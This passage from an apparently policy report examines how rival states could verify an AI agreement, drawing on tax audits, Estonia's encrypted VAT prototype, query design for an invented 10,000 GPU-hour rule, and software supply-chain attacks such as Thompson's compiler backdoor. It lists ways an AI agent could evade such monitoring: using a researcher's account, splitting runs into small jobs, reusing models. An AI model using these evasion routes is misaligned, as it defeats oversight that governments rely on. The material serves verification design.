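- Nobody may decompile the software, which means reconstructing readable code from the finished program.
- When the work ends, the IRS returns the software and deletes its copies. Everyone who had access certifies, under penalty of perjury, that they have kept none.
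- Outside experts agree not to disclose the software and not to help develop software for a similar purpose for two years.

The last safeguard addresses what people remember, which deleting files cannot erase. It would seriously restrict an AI researcher, who could hardly remain an expert after two years away from the field. It would also be hard to enforce internationally, because an expert who returned to a rival country could pass on a method in one conversation, and an American court could do little about it.

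The order in which the IRS must seek evidence would be more useful to an AI agreement. Inspectors could start with logs, then run the lab's program under agreed conditions, and examine source code only if a specific question remained. This would work for a rule on the size of training runs, but less well for a ban on certain research methods, which may be visible only in the code.

### Estonia's encrypted VAT trial

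Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on the difference between what a company charges for its goods and what it paid for its materials. Estonia's Tax and Customs Board estimated in 2013 that the country was losing more than €220 million a year in unpaid VAT. Companies often evaded the tax by not declaring sales to other companies. The board would have needed 11 years to check one year's risky transactions with its existing methods.

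Estonia's government proposed that companies report every month on their invoices with any partner they did more than €1,000 of business with. The tax board could then match each seller's invoices with the buyer's. Companies objected to the cost and the risk to their secrets. The Estonian Traders Association feared that a tax official might copy the database and use it later in a business career. In December 2013, the president blocked the law, objecting in part to "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

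Researchers at Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, then worked with the tax board on a prototype that could do the matching without showing anyone the invoices. *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* (Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, 2015) describes the prototype, which used secure multi-party computation, a technique in which several computers jointly analyse data that none of them can read.

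#### How the prototype hid the invoices

The technique relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Suppose an invoice is for €1,200, and the computers keep only the last four digits of any sum. The company's computer picks two random numbers, such as 4,731 and 8,056, and calculates a third, 8,413, so that the three add up to 21,200, which becomes 1,200 when only the last four digits are kept. It sends one piece to each of three servers.

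The servers can add two invoices without seeing either. If a second invoice is for €300, its pieces might be 6,120, 2,945 and 1,235. Each server adds its two pieces and drops any fifth digit, giving 851, 1,001 and 9,648. These add up to 11,500, and dropping the fifth digit again gives the combined total of €1,500. Comparing or multiplying hidden numbers takes more work, because the servers have to exchange messages. The invoices stay secret only if the organisations running the servers do not pool what they hold.

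Bogdanov and colleagues proposed three hosts with different interests: the tax board, the Traders Association, and a state agency under the Ministry of Justice that maintains sensitive registers. Each company would split its own data before sending it. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) recommends that data owners in such systems apply the protection on their own premises before releasing anything.

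The prototype ran three tests:

1. For each pair of companies, it compared the seller's declared sales, S, with the buyer's declared purchases, P. If S was less than P, it flagged the buyer, who might be claiming tax back on purchases that never happened.
2. It divided the total of a company's listed sales invoices by the total sales in its main tax return. A low result, for example under 30%, suggested that the company had left invoices out.
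3. It also marked the business partners of flagged companies as potentially risky.

The tax board would receive only the risk scores. It could then request the detailed records of suspicious companies, while other companies' records stayed encrypted. A score would give the board a reason to investigate but would not establish fraud. In the first test, for example, the mismatch could also mean that the seller had hidden a sale.

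The version that Bogdanov and colleagues built assumed that the servers would follow the agreed procedure. A dishonest server might not, so they added other controls. The tax board could compare encrypted totals with figures in the companies' ordinary tax returns, and auditing techniques could check the computation. The hosts of the other servers could refuse to take part if the board asked so many questions that it might work out what the hidden invoices contained. An AI agreement could give a neutral third party a similar veto.

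#### Speed, and the board's objections

Building the prototype took three and a half months of one person's work. The researchers tested it on artificial data for up to 2,000 companies, using three 12-core servers on a local network. The real system would have to handle 80,000 companies and 50 million transactions a month. They estimated that the prototype could process a month's data in ten days on about €20,000 of hardware. The tax board was already processing VAT returns in three days, so the ten-day estimate caused some concern. The researchers expected that better algorithms and hardware could make the system about ten times faster.

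The tax board accepted that the prototype would protect data better than existing technology, but its risk analysts worried most about having to reveal their tests. They were used to keeping secret how they chose suspects, as tax authorities commonly do. All three hosts had to know the program they were running, so the Traders Association would have learned how the board looked for fraud. The director general liked the idea of greater openness but said it would require significant changes to how the board worked. Without those changes, the researchers would need an efficient way to hide the tests as well as the data.

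The board never put the system into use. The government revised the law to give companies more time and to address other concerns, and the president did not block it again. The board went ahead with an unencrypted database, planned for late 2014, and agreed to consider the encrypted approach for future projects.

Cybernetica later tested the system on rented cloud servers. Its *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies* reports that large encrypted computations there can be "extremely cost-efficient". Cybernetica sells the technology, so this is not independent evidence. But cost does not seem to have been the deciding factor in Estonia, where the tax board had been largely unconcerned about the price of the hardware.

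*Students and Taxes* (2016) describes how Estonian statisticians used the same technology in 2015 to link about ten million real tax records with university records. They wanted to know whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. The analysis contained no fraud-detection methods, so the tax board risked less by letting others see the program.

The trial shows that a tax authority can find suspicious records without reading everyone's. It is weaker evidence that an inspector would choose to work this way. Once the law had passed, the board could collect the invoices unencrypted, and encryption would only have made its work slower and its tests less secret. In an AI agreement, neither country could order the other's labs to hand over everything, so both would have a stronger reason to accept these drawbacks.

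With VAT, tax authorities can also check a seller's record of a sale against the record kept by the buyer, whose interests are partly opposed to the seller's. A lab's experiments usually leave no matching entry in anyone else's books, although its purchases of chips and electricity do.

### Penalties that a rival state cannot impose

German and American tax authorities can rely on imperfect access because they have power over the companies they examine. In Germany, a company that fails to provide any of the three forms of access can be fined up to €25,000, according to the accounting firm Deloitte. Pappelbaum describes a further penalty for companies that delay an audit. If a company refuses to cooperate, the authority may also estimate its income and tax the estimate. The state can prosecute people who falsify tax records, and employees who know about the fraud can report it to the state.

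A rival state cannot use these powers to fine a foreign lab, search its offices or prosecute its staff. Only the lab's own government could do so. Even if a breach is discovered, the damage may be harder to repair than with taxes, because a lab cannot unlearn a banned method. A tax authority that discovers a false return years later can often still collect the money.

Tax authorities cooperate across borders. Germany's Fiscal Code, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), allows simultaneous and joint audits with countries outside the European Union, and foreign officials may follow an investigation by electronic link. Germany provides this help only to countries that do the same for it. The two authorities can write a joint report, but each works within its own legal system. Both usually want the company to pay its taxes, whereas a government in an AI agreement might want its lab to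 pass the inspection regardless of what the records contain.

The prospect of losing access to the other side's labs in return could still discourage a country from openly refusing an inspection. The two countries could also agree in advance that a refusal counts against the host, much as a German company that withholds its books may face an estimated tax bill. But neither measure deters a forgery that the inspector never notices. German tax law can let a company run the examiner's search on its own software because the company faces punishment for a false answer. An inspector from a rival state would instead need technical evidence that the agreed program ran on genuine records.

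## Turning a treaty rule into a query with fixed answers

A treaty might say that AI agents must not start large training runs on their own. Diplomats could sign that sentence without agreeing on what "large", "start" and "on their own" mean. Whoever turns it into a query has to define all three terms, because the program will apply the definitions it is given even if they are bad.

### What a query has to specify

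A query has five parts:

- the fields it reads, such as a job's start time or the number of chips it used
- the period it covers
- the decision rule that turns those fields into an answer
- the permitted answers
- the meaning of each answer, including what it leaves open

Even a single number can need a long definition. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. In 2025 the European Commission explained how to count them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One permitted method uses this formula:

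C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the most operations a chip can do per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips reached. If a lab generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, or exploratory research that helps only by teaching the staff something. Excluding exploratory research makes sense in a law about finished models, but in an agreement on research it would leave out the experiments the agreement is meant to restrict.

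The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of up to 30% of the reported figure. A lab that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the threshold. A query that uses such estimates needs a permitted answer for cases where the error margin crosses the threshold.

The drafters also decide how much detail an answer includes. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want automated checkers to report which dataset violated which provision, because a developer who sees only "non-compliant" doesn't know what to fix. They accept that an outside auditor may have to work with less detail. A sealed query could give the host a private list of the records behind the answer and give the inspector only the answer.

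### Four kinds of query

The easiest query checks items against a list. An agreement might let certain chips run only approved AI models, and a program could compare each model's fingerprint with the approved list. An altered copy of a banned model has a new fingerprint, so it would pass a check against a list of banned models but fail a check against a list of approved ones. Scher leans towards approved lists for a different reason, that it is hard to rule out that an unlisted model can do restricted research.

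A count or sum is harder, because every relevant record must be present and correctly categorised. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that labs measure how much computing goes to experiments that humans design and code, and how much to those that AI models design and code. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect that labs already track their computing closely to control costs. The main difficulty is sorting it by purpose. They suggest software that labels each job as it enters the cluster, but labs organise their research differently, so one lab's "experimentation" may not match another's.

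A threshold test reports only whether a count exceeds a limit. This reveals less than the count itself, but a small error near the limit can reverse the answer. The drafters also have to choose a unit. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a limit on computing can apply to total operations or to operations per second. Job logs can show whether a training run exceeded a total. A limit on speed applies to what a group of chips could do, so an inspector could check it from an inventory without logs.

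The hardest rules to turn into queries are those that require a judgement of meaning. Scher's example of a useful finding is that a piece of code "implements a novel training algorithm", and no field in any record contains that fact. Language models might be able to make such judgements, but using them would create other problems. Drafters can also replace the judgement with a number, as California's legislators did in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how an early draft covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version set fixed amounts of computing and money instead. Those are much easier to check, but a developer with a more efficient method can build an equally capable model without reaching them.

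### An invented example: the 10,000 GPU-hour rule

The following rule and records are invented. Suppose an agreement bars AI agents from launching training jobs of more than 10,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the Commission's formula gives 1.4 × 10^22 operations for 10,000 GPU-hours. This is slightly above the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run.

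The query reads the lab's job table, which has one row per job. It uses five fields: the job's purpose, the type of account that launched it ("human" or "agent"), the number of GPUs, the start time and the end time. The table covers every job that started in the quarter, and the program runs two weeks after the quarter ends so the last jobs have time to finish.

```
Question: Did an AI agent launch a training job
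          of more than 10,000 GPU-hours this quarter?

if the table is missing, unreadable or in the wrong format:
    return "error"

doubt = false
for each job in the table:
    if purpose is filled in and is not "training": skip this job
    if launcher is filled in and is not "agent": skip this job
    if gpus, start and end are all filled in:
        gpu_hours = gpus × hours from start to end
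        if gpu_hours is 10,000 or less: skip this job
    if any of the five fields is blank:
        doubt = true
    else:
        return "yes"

if doubt: return "unsure"
return "no"
```

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yes | At least one row shows an agent launching a training job above the limit |
| No | No row shows this, and no blank field leaves it open |
| Unsure | No row clearly shows a breach, but a row with a blank field might be one |
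| Error | The program could not read the table, so the result is no evidence either way |

The program is short enough for both sides to check by hand. It can still give wrong answers when it runs exactly as written on a table that nobody has forged:

| What happened | What the table records | Answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent launches a 20,000 GPU-hour job through a researcher's account | Launcher: human | No | Yes |
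| A researcher launches the same job through an agent's account | Launcher: agent | Yes | No |
| An agent splits a 30,000 GPU-hour run into four equal jobs | Four jobs of 7,500 GPU-hours | No | Yes |
| A logging fault enters 0 for the GPUs in an agent's 12,000 GPU-hour job | 0 GPU-hours | No | Yes |
| A logging fault loses the launcher of a researcher's 12,000 GPU-hour job | Launcher: blank | Unsure | No |

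#### Shared accounts

Giving every agent its own account would prevent the simplest mix-ups, but it would not settle what "launch" means. An agent might design an experiment, write the code and prepare the job, then ask a researcher to press a button. Chan and colleagues propose that labs list which actions, such as starting training runs, their AI systems may take without human approval. They warn that the list may not match practice, because a lab might grant exceptions freely or approve requests without looking at them. In the invented job table, a researcher who approves 50 jobs in a minute looks the same as one who studies each job. The drafters could add a field for the time between request and approval, but a lab could easily add a delay.

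#### Split jobs

Labs often split training runs into several jobs for ordinary reasons. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta with 24,000 GPUs between them. Jobs there could run for at most seven days, and a more important job could interrupt them after two hours. A training run lasting several weeks therefore appeared as several jobs, sometimes with different identification numbers. Under a seven-day limit, a job on 56 GPUs can use at most 9,408 GPU-hours, so an agent could train a model on 56 GPUs for a year without any row exceeding the 10,000 GPU-hour threshold.

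One remedy is to give every training run a label and add up the jobs that share it. Someone trying to evade the rule could use a new label for each piece. The program could instead follow the saved models, treating two jobs as one run if the second continues from a model that the first produced. But many unrelated projects start from the same base model, so this could merge months of separate work into one "run" and return a false "yes". The drafters would need to say when a continuation becomes a new project, which comes close to a judgement of meaning.

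A run can also be split between data centres. Scher and Thiergart point out that progress in training across separate clusters could make small clusters useful for large runs. A query that reads only one cluster's table would miss such a run, so the host would have to supply the tables of all its clusters together.

#### Missing fields

The program treats a blank field as a reason for doubt, but many logging systems fill blanks with a zero or a default value. A zero in the GPU field makes any job look tiny. The program should therefore reject impossible values as well as blanks, such as a training job that has no GPUs or ends before it starts.

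A missing row is worse than a missing field because the query's result gives no sign of it. Marino and Lane identify incomplete input as a main cause of wrong findings of compliance. Checks outside the query are needed to confirm that the table is complete.

### How small errors become false alarms

A false alarm here is a "yes" about a lab that has kept the rule. Kokolis and colleagues report that users of Meta's two clusters submitted about 11,600 jobs a day, or about 1,044,000 in a 90-day quarter. A badly designed query that wrongly flagged one job in every thousand would produce about 1,044 false alarms a quarter.

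Checking size first removes most of them, since over 90% of the jobs on Meta's clusters used less than one eight-GPU server. The jobs used a little over 150 million GPU-hours in total over 11 months, so only about 15,000 of them could have exceeded 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 4,100 in a quarter. If humans launched all 4,100, every one was a training job, and the table wrongly lists an agent as the launcher of one in a thousand, there would be about four false alarms that quarter.

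Four flagged jobs would be manageable if a person could look into each one. But the query returns one answer for the whole quarter, and a single mistake is enough to make it "yes". If each of n jobs has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of a false "yes" is:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^4,100 ≈ 98%

An honest lab would fail in almost every quarter. For its chance of failing in a given quarter to drop to 5%, the table could list the wrong launcher for only about one in 80,000 large jobs. Meta tuned its automatic checks for faulty hardware so that fewer than 1% of successful jobs had a failed check. That may be good enough for maintenance, but a 1% error rate in this query would mean 41 false accusations a quarter.

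The drafters could require two records to agree before the program returns "yes", such as the account name and the agent's own transcript. If each record was wrong about one job in a thousand, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same job once in a million jobs. In practice the errors may share a cause, such as an agent's account being registered to the wrong person. Requiring agreement also helps a cheat, who can prevent a "yes" by falsifying only one record. Baker and colleagues describe a related limit on verification by sampling and approximation, where small violations may be indistinguishable from statistical noise.

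### Who drafts the query, and how both sides test it

The inspector knows what the rule is meant to prevent, and the host knows what its records contain. An inspector drafting alone may write a query that depends on fields the lab doesn't keep or uses in an unexpected way, while a host drafting alone can choose definitions that its own work happens to satisfy. In one workable arrangement, the host would describe its tables without revealing their contents, the inspector would write the first draft, and specialists from both sides would agree on the final text.

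Baker and colleagues show how a range of policy goals could become rules about measurable properties of models, data and code. They stress that checking such a rule is separate from showing that it serves its purpose. For example, specialists can confirm that a program finds jobs above 10,000 GPU-hours, but the negotiators should choose the threshold because it depends on which research the governments want to stop.

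Both sides can test the draft on synthetic records, which are made-up job tables. These contain no secrets, so everyone can see every row. The inspector could write tables that hide violations, and the host could write tables full of innocent work that looks suspicious. They should agree on the right answer to each case before running the program. If they cannot agree whether four linked jobs count as one run, the rule is at fault, and they have found the problem before it causes a dispute over a real lab. The tests should include edge cases, such as a job of exactly 10,000 GPU-hours or one that runs through a clock change.

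Large tests can also set an upper limit on the program's error rate. If a program makes no mistakes on n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate on similar cases is below 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 80,000 would take about 240,000 cases, which a computer can generate quickly. The result applies only to the kinds of error the testers thought to include, and it does not measure how often the lab's staff use the wrong account. To measure that, the host could run the query privately on its past records and investigate whatever the query flags, before any answer counts.

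### Revising a query when the lab changes

A query can start giving misleading results even if nobody edits it. Kokolis and colleagues found that software updates and new kinds of work kept changing Meta's clusters. When engineers added a new health check, the recorded failure rate tended to rise, because the check detected faults that had probably already been there. A lab that improved its detection of agent activity might likewise appear to have more breaches.

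Other changes can hide breaches. If a lab moved its agents to a new scheduling system with its own table, the query would still read the old table and return "no", even if the new table showed a breach. The host should therefore be required to report such changes in advance. Both sides would then revise the query, rerun all the old tests and add new ones. They would keep the earlier version for checking earlier records.

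The limit needs revision too. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, does about a third as many operations per second as an H100, so 10,000 GPU-hours allows about three times as much training on an H100. Counting in H100-equivalents would correct for the difference between chips, but not for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and the European Commission plans to review its guidelines as technology develops.

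The Commission can revise its guidelines alone, whereas rival governments would both have to agree to any revision. A host could exploit this by changing its systems often and disputing each new draft, so that the query returned "error" for months. The agreement could require the lab to keep producing the old table until both sides approve a replacement.

### What narrow queries miss

The 10,000 GPU-hour query reads five fields and no code, and its output is one of four words. Even a program with a hidden flaw would have little access to the lab's methods. The answer also reveals less than the underlying figures. Chan and colleagues give a rating of highly sensitive to data on how a lab divides its computing, because it shows competitors the lab's resources and productivity. A "no" reveals only that agents launched no recorded training job above the agreed size, although an inspector who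 could repeatedly change that limit might work out the size of the largest job.

The same narrowness means the rule doesn't cover a lot of research. Scher notes that about half of the innovations in Barnett's study took at most about 10^21 operations to develop. That is about 700 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of full speed, far below the limit. Agents already run experiments on this scale. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5,000 would buy 2,500 GPU-hours, and an agent could use them all on one job and stay well below the limit.

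Agents could also avoid large training jobs by using models that already exist. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model to train a new one can cut the computing needed by a factor of up to about ten. A job that would have taken 90,000 GPU-hours might then take 9,000. A developer can also use more computing when the model answers questions. Using 100 to 1,000 times more at that stage usually cuts the computing needed for training by a factor of about 100. The query would not count this extra computing, because the lab would not record it as training.

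The drafters could lower the limit to 500 GPU-hours, but many more jobs would then be large enough to cause a false alarm. They could also add a query for the total GPU-hours of all jobs launched by agents. That total would count, for example, 200 experiments of 700 GPU-hours each, which the original query would miss. But an exact total would also reveal to a rival how heavily the lab relies on automated research.

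## How both sides can trust the analysis software

Both sides can check the source code of the 10,000 GPU-hour query by hand, but a processor cannot run source code directly. A compiler, which is itself a program, must first translate it into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor follows. Someone then copies the binary to the lab's machine, and someone may later replace it with a newer version. At any of these steps, either side could alter the program without changing the source code that both reviewed.

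| Point of failure | What the inspector fears | What the host fears |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | A hidden flaw turns some breaches into "no" | A hidden flaw lets secrets out |
| Compiling | The host's build weakens the test | The inspector's build adds a leak |
| Delivery | The host runs a different program | The inspector supplies a doctored copy |
| Updates | A new version overlooks more | A new version reads or sends more |

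### Reviewing the source together

In a joint source review, the host's engineers look for any way the program could send out more than a permitted answer, while the inspector's engineers look for any way it could report "no" despite a breach. Each team has a strong motive to find anything the other might have planted.

Reviewers can only judge the files they receive. In 2024, investigators found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. The attacker had put a malicious file in the package distributed for compiling but not in the public code repository, so someone who read the whole repository would have missed it. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues discuss the case in *Attestable Builds* (2025) as an example of how finished software can differ from its source code. A joint review would therefore have to cover the build instructions, the libraries and every other file that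 affects the binary.

This can be far more material than the query itself. Hugenroth and colleagues wrote under 5,000 lines of code for a prototype that compiles software securely. The system image it starts from, which includes an operating system and compilers, is about 1.5 gigabytes. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems confidentially, explains that a vulnerability in any layer of the software inside an enclave can defeat the enclave's protection. Designers of an inspection program should therefore remove whatever it doesn't need, such as networking.

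Small programs also make formal verification practical. This means writing a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. For the GPU-hour query, a proof that the program always returns one of its four permitted words would reassure the host, although it wouldn't rule out leaks by other routes, such as the time the program takes. The inspector would want a proof that the program never returns "no" when a complete row shows an agent launching a training job above the limit. Both properties could be proved for a program that misses a run split into four jobs, because the specification doesn't cover split jobs.

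### Compiling the source twice

If both sides approve the source code and the host compiles it, the inspector cannot easily tell whether the binary matches it, because machine instructions are hard to read. A host that receives a binary from the inspector has the same problem.

Attackers exploited this gap in 2020, when they broke into the build server of SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software. Their malware replaced a source file while the server was compiling an update. The change never appeared in the company's repository, and only a forensic examination of the build machines revealed it. By then the company had distributed the update to many customers, including government agencies.

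A reproducible build guards against tampering during compilation. Each side compiles the agreed source on its own machine, using the same compiler and settings, and takes a fingerprint of the result. If the fingerprints match, neither machine has added anything to the program. Remote attestation can then show that the program running in the protected hardware has the same fingerprint, so each side knows that the other has not replaced or altered the program.

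However, the same source often produces slightly different binaries. A compiler may insert the date, the name of the folder it worked in, or a random identifier, and it may process files in a different order on another machine. Any such difference changes the fingerprint. Debian, a free operating system made up of many software packages, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of its packages that were not reproducible fell from 6.1% in its 2017 release to 2.0% in its 2023 release.

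Most software that runs in enclaves does not meet this standard. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 applications and found that 88 were missing public source code, a reference to compare it with, or both. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and matched the fingerprint for ten, three of them only with information from the developers. For the remaining 91% of applications, attestation could confirm that a program with a certain fingerprint was running, but outsiders could not connect that fingerprint to any source code.

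The study's findings about current practice are discouraging, but they don't rule out reproducible builds for an inspection program. Ten of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed said they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility, and many of the technical obstacles, such as embedded dates, have known remedies. Two governments commissioning a small program could require its builds to match before it reads any records.

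Identical binaries have one drawback for the inspector. Hugenroth and colleagues note that attackers can practise on their own copy and expect exactly the same result in the real inspection. A dishonest host could look for an oddly formatted record that makes the program crash or skip a row, then place it in the real logs. The inspector's best defence is a program that accepts only a simple, fixed format and returns "error" for anything else.

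### When the compiler itself is corrupt

Matching fingerprints prove little if both sides used the same corrupt compiler. A US Air Force report described this danger in 1974, and the computer scientist Ken Thompson made it famous in "Reflections on Trusting Trust", his 1984 Turing Award lecture. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a chosen program.
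2. The attacker adds an instruction that makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into any new copy of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this version and then deletes the changes from the source.

The compiler's source now looks clean, but compiling it with the corrupt binary produces another corrupt binary. Reading the source of the compiler and the inspection program would therefore not reveal the corruption.

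David Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. To check compiler A, the two sides compile its source with an unrelated compiler, B. This produces a new copy of A that should behave identically to the original, though its instructions differ because B translates code differently. They then use the new copy to compile A's source again. If A is clean and its builds are reproducible, the result will match, byte for byte, the binary that the original A produces from the same source. A mismatch would mean the original might be corrupt.

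The test fails only if B contains a matching trick. The inspector and the host could each repeat the test with a compiler they chose, so neither would have to trust the other's. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that the method still needs a trustworthy compiler and machine to start from. The Bootstrappable Builds project works on this problem by building modern systems from as little precompiled code as possible.

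### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds for software that is hard to make reproducible. The compiling happens once, inside protected hardware:

1. The hardware starts a published system image and measures it.
2. A monitoring program in the image records a fingerprint of the source code and build instructions.
3. The build runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area that prevents it from changing the recorded fingerprint.
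4. The monitoring program records the binary's fingerprint, and the hardware signs a certificate containing all three fingerprints.

Anyone who trusts the hardware can check the certificate without compiling anything. Hugenroth and colleagues tested the method on eleven pieces of software, including five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. Compiling everything took 82 minutes normally and 94 minutes with their method (14% more). A stronger sandbox raised the time to 134 minutes (62% more than normal). Starting the protected system added about 42 seconds. These delays would hardly matter for a program that the two sides compile a few times a year.

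It is less clear whether both sides would trust the hardware. An attestable build requires them to trust the company that made the chip, whereas a reproducible build lets each side rely on its own machine. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on protected hardware from three vendors. If the results match, the binary is sound as long as at least one vendor is honest. A Chinese inspector might not regard two American chipmakers as independent of each other, so at least one of the vendors should probably be Chinese.

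Hugenroth and colleagues' method does not entirely replace reproducible builds, because they recommend using one to make the first system image. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe a system from their company, Confidential.ai, that includes this step. Outsiders can rebuild its image from public source code and check its fingerprint. The design assumes that nobody physically attacks the machine, which may not hold in an AI lab's own data centre.

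If both sides hold the source, a reproducible build gives them stronger assurance than an attestable one. Attestable builds are more useful when the inspector wants to keep a test secret. With Kettle, the inspector could send encrypted source into the protected machine, and the machine's operator would never see it. The host could learn from the certificate which hidden source produced the program, but not whether that source was harmless. Arko and Asad acknowledge that their system proves where software came from, not what it is meant to do. The host would need another check on the hidden source, such as the automated audits inside protected hardware that Imamura (2026) proposes in *Attestable Audit*.

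### Zero-knowledge compilation

In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) replace the protected hardware with a mathematical proof. They run a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated processor that records each step of a computation and produces a proof that the steps were carried out correctly. The proof links the fingerprint of the source, the identity of the compiler and the compiled output. In their tests, verification correctly failed whenever they changed any of the three or attached an old proof to different code.

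The method is currently very slow. Ron and Monperrus compiled 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from two cryptography libraries. The random programs took a median of 79 seconds, compared with 0.009 seconds for ordinary compiling. The largest file, at 83 kilobytes, took over 16 minutes and produced a 114-megabyte proof.

Checking a proof took about 50 seconds. An inspector who already had the source and the compiler could compile a typical test program more than 5,000 times in that time. Zero-knowledge compilation would therefore make sense mainly when one side cannot repeat the build and no chipmaker is acceptable to both sides. The published version doesn't yet work for a secret test, because the verifier uses the source text to check its fingerprint. The published version also uses a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines that cannot handle some features of ordinary C programs.

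Thompson's problem remains, because the two sides must agree on the compiler before they start. If that compiler was designed to insert a backdoor, a valid proof would still show that it ran correctly. CompCert, a C compiler, has a formal proof that it translates source code correctly, but Ron and Monperrus point out that this proof doesn't show which source a given binary came from. Running a verified compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine could in principle show both which source the binary came from and that it was translated correctly.

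### The Huawei centre in Britain

Britain has already tried inspecting the source code of a company it did not fully trust. In November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone and internet networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff generally needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. An oversight board reported on the centre's work each year. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

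The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes a new building that could hold all of Huawei's source code and that British security teams and Huawei's headquarters had both approved. In 2018 the centre had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. Joint review was working reasonably well, and an annual audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young found no major concerns about the centre's independence from Huawei.

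The centre could not show that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. The board was still satisfied in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 it lowered its conclusion to "only limited assurance", and Computer Weekly reported that one reason was the centre's inability to match the reviewed code to the running software.

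By early 2019, Huawei had managed a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The centre had not finished checking builds of three more products. Its engineers found build machines with many leftover files from earlier jobs, compilers that gave different results from the same source, and components with the same version number but significantly different contents. Many of the build environments were hard to recreate in Banbury. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings.

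The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But innocent differences from such a disorderly build process would make deliberate tampering much harder to spot. The HCSEC Oversight Board also stressed that matching a binary to its source code gives no assurance that the software is secure.

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later reported that the centre had verified the link for eight product builds, and Huawei promised to provide it for all official versions of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this improvement would last, because each match was still "a bespoke project" and not a routine result of Huawei's build process. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that matching had progressed as expected, but that the quality of Huawei's software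 had not improved overall.

The mismatch reduced official confidence in Huawei's equipment but did not lead the government to remove it. In July 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared that a change in American export rules would prevent the centre from giving enough assurance about those products.

An inspection program should be much easier to match to its source code than Huawei's products were. It would be small, and its designers could require reproducible builds from the start, whereas the centre had to impose them on a large body of existing code. An AI lab's own training software is more like Huawei's code, and an inspector trying to match the lab's reviewed code to the programs running on its cluster could meet the same disorder. Verifying the first eight Huawei builds took about nine years, even though the British government had commercial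 leverage because Huawei wanted to keep selling to British operators.

### Two independent versions

Two teams, one from each side, could separately write the program from the same specification. Both versions would run on the same records. If their outputs matched, the system would release the answer. Otherwise, it would release only the word "disagreement".

This means a flaw hidden in the host's version cannot by itself give the inspector a false "no". It also limits a subtler kind of spying on the host, in which the inspector's program sends out a secret through its choice of permitted answers. For example, it might return "yes" if the lab uses a certain training method and "no" otherwise. With two versions, the inspector's program can only cause a disagreement. A disagreement still reveals something, so the host would want each one investigated and a limit on how many can occur. The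 inspector would also want them investigated, because the host could otherwise block every "yes" by making its own version disagree.

The teams could also use different programming languages and compilers, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to produce a false answer.

But the two versions can agree on a wrong answer. In the GPU-hour query, both teams would read the launcher field as the specification tells them to, so both versions would miss an agent that used a researcher's account. A second version also doubles the code that reads the lab's secrets, and each side must review the other's version as carefully as it would a single shared program.

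### Random choice and spare copies

Random choice can help with checking the machines that run the program, which are harder to compare than copies of software. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical machines loaded with the approved software. The inspector picks one at random to run the query and three others to take apart. If the host has tampered with every machine, the inspector will have three altered ones to examine. The host's best odds come from tampering with exactly two, which gives about a 13% chance that an altered machine runs the query while the three examined ones are clean.

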